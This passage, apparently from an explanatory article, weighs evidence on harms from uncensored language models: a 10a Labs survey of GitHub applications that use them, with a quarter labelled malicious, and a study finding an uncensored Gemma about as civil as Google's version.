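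The applications people build with the models are slightly better evidence. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. The rest could have legitimate uses, and the largest category was general chatbots. These labels also came from a language model without a human check, and they describe each application's purpose without showing how anyone has used it.

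None of these figures measures abusive language. The uncensored Gemma that Hawkins and colleagues tested was about as civil as Google's own version, so a million downloads of it would have added little abuse online unless its users had asked for abuse. Estimating the harm would require a sample of what people ask these models to write and what they do with the answers. Almost nobody can collect such a sample for models running on private computers.
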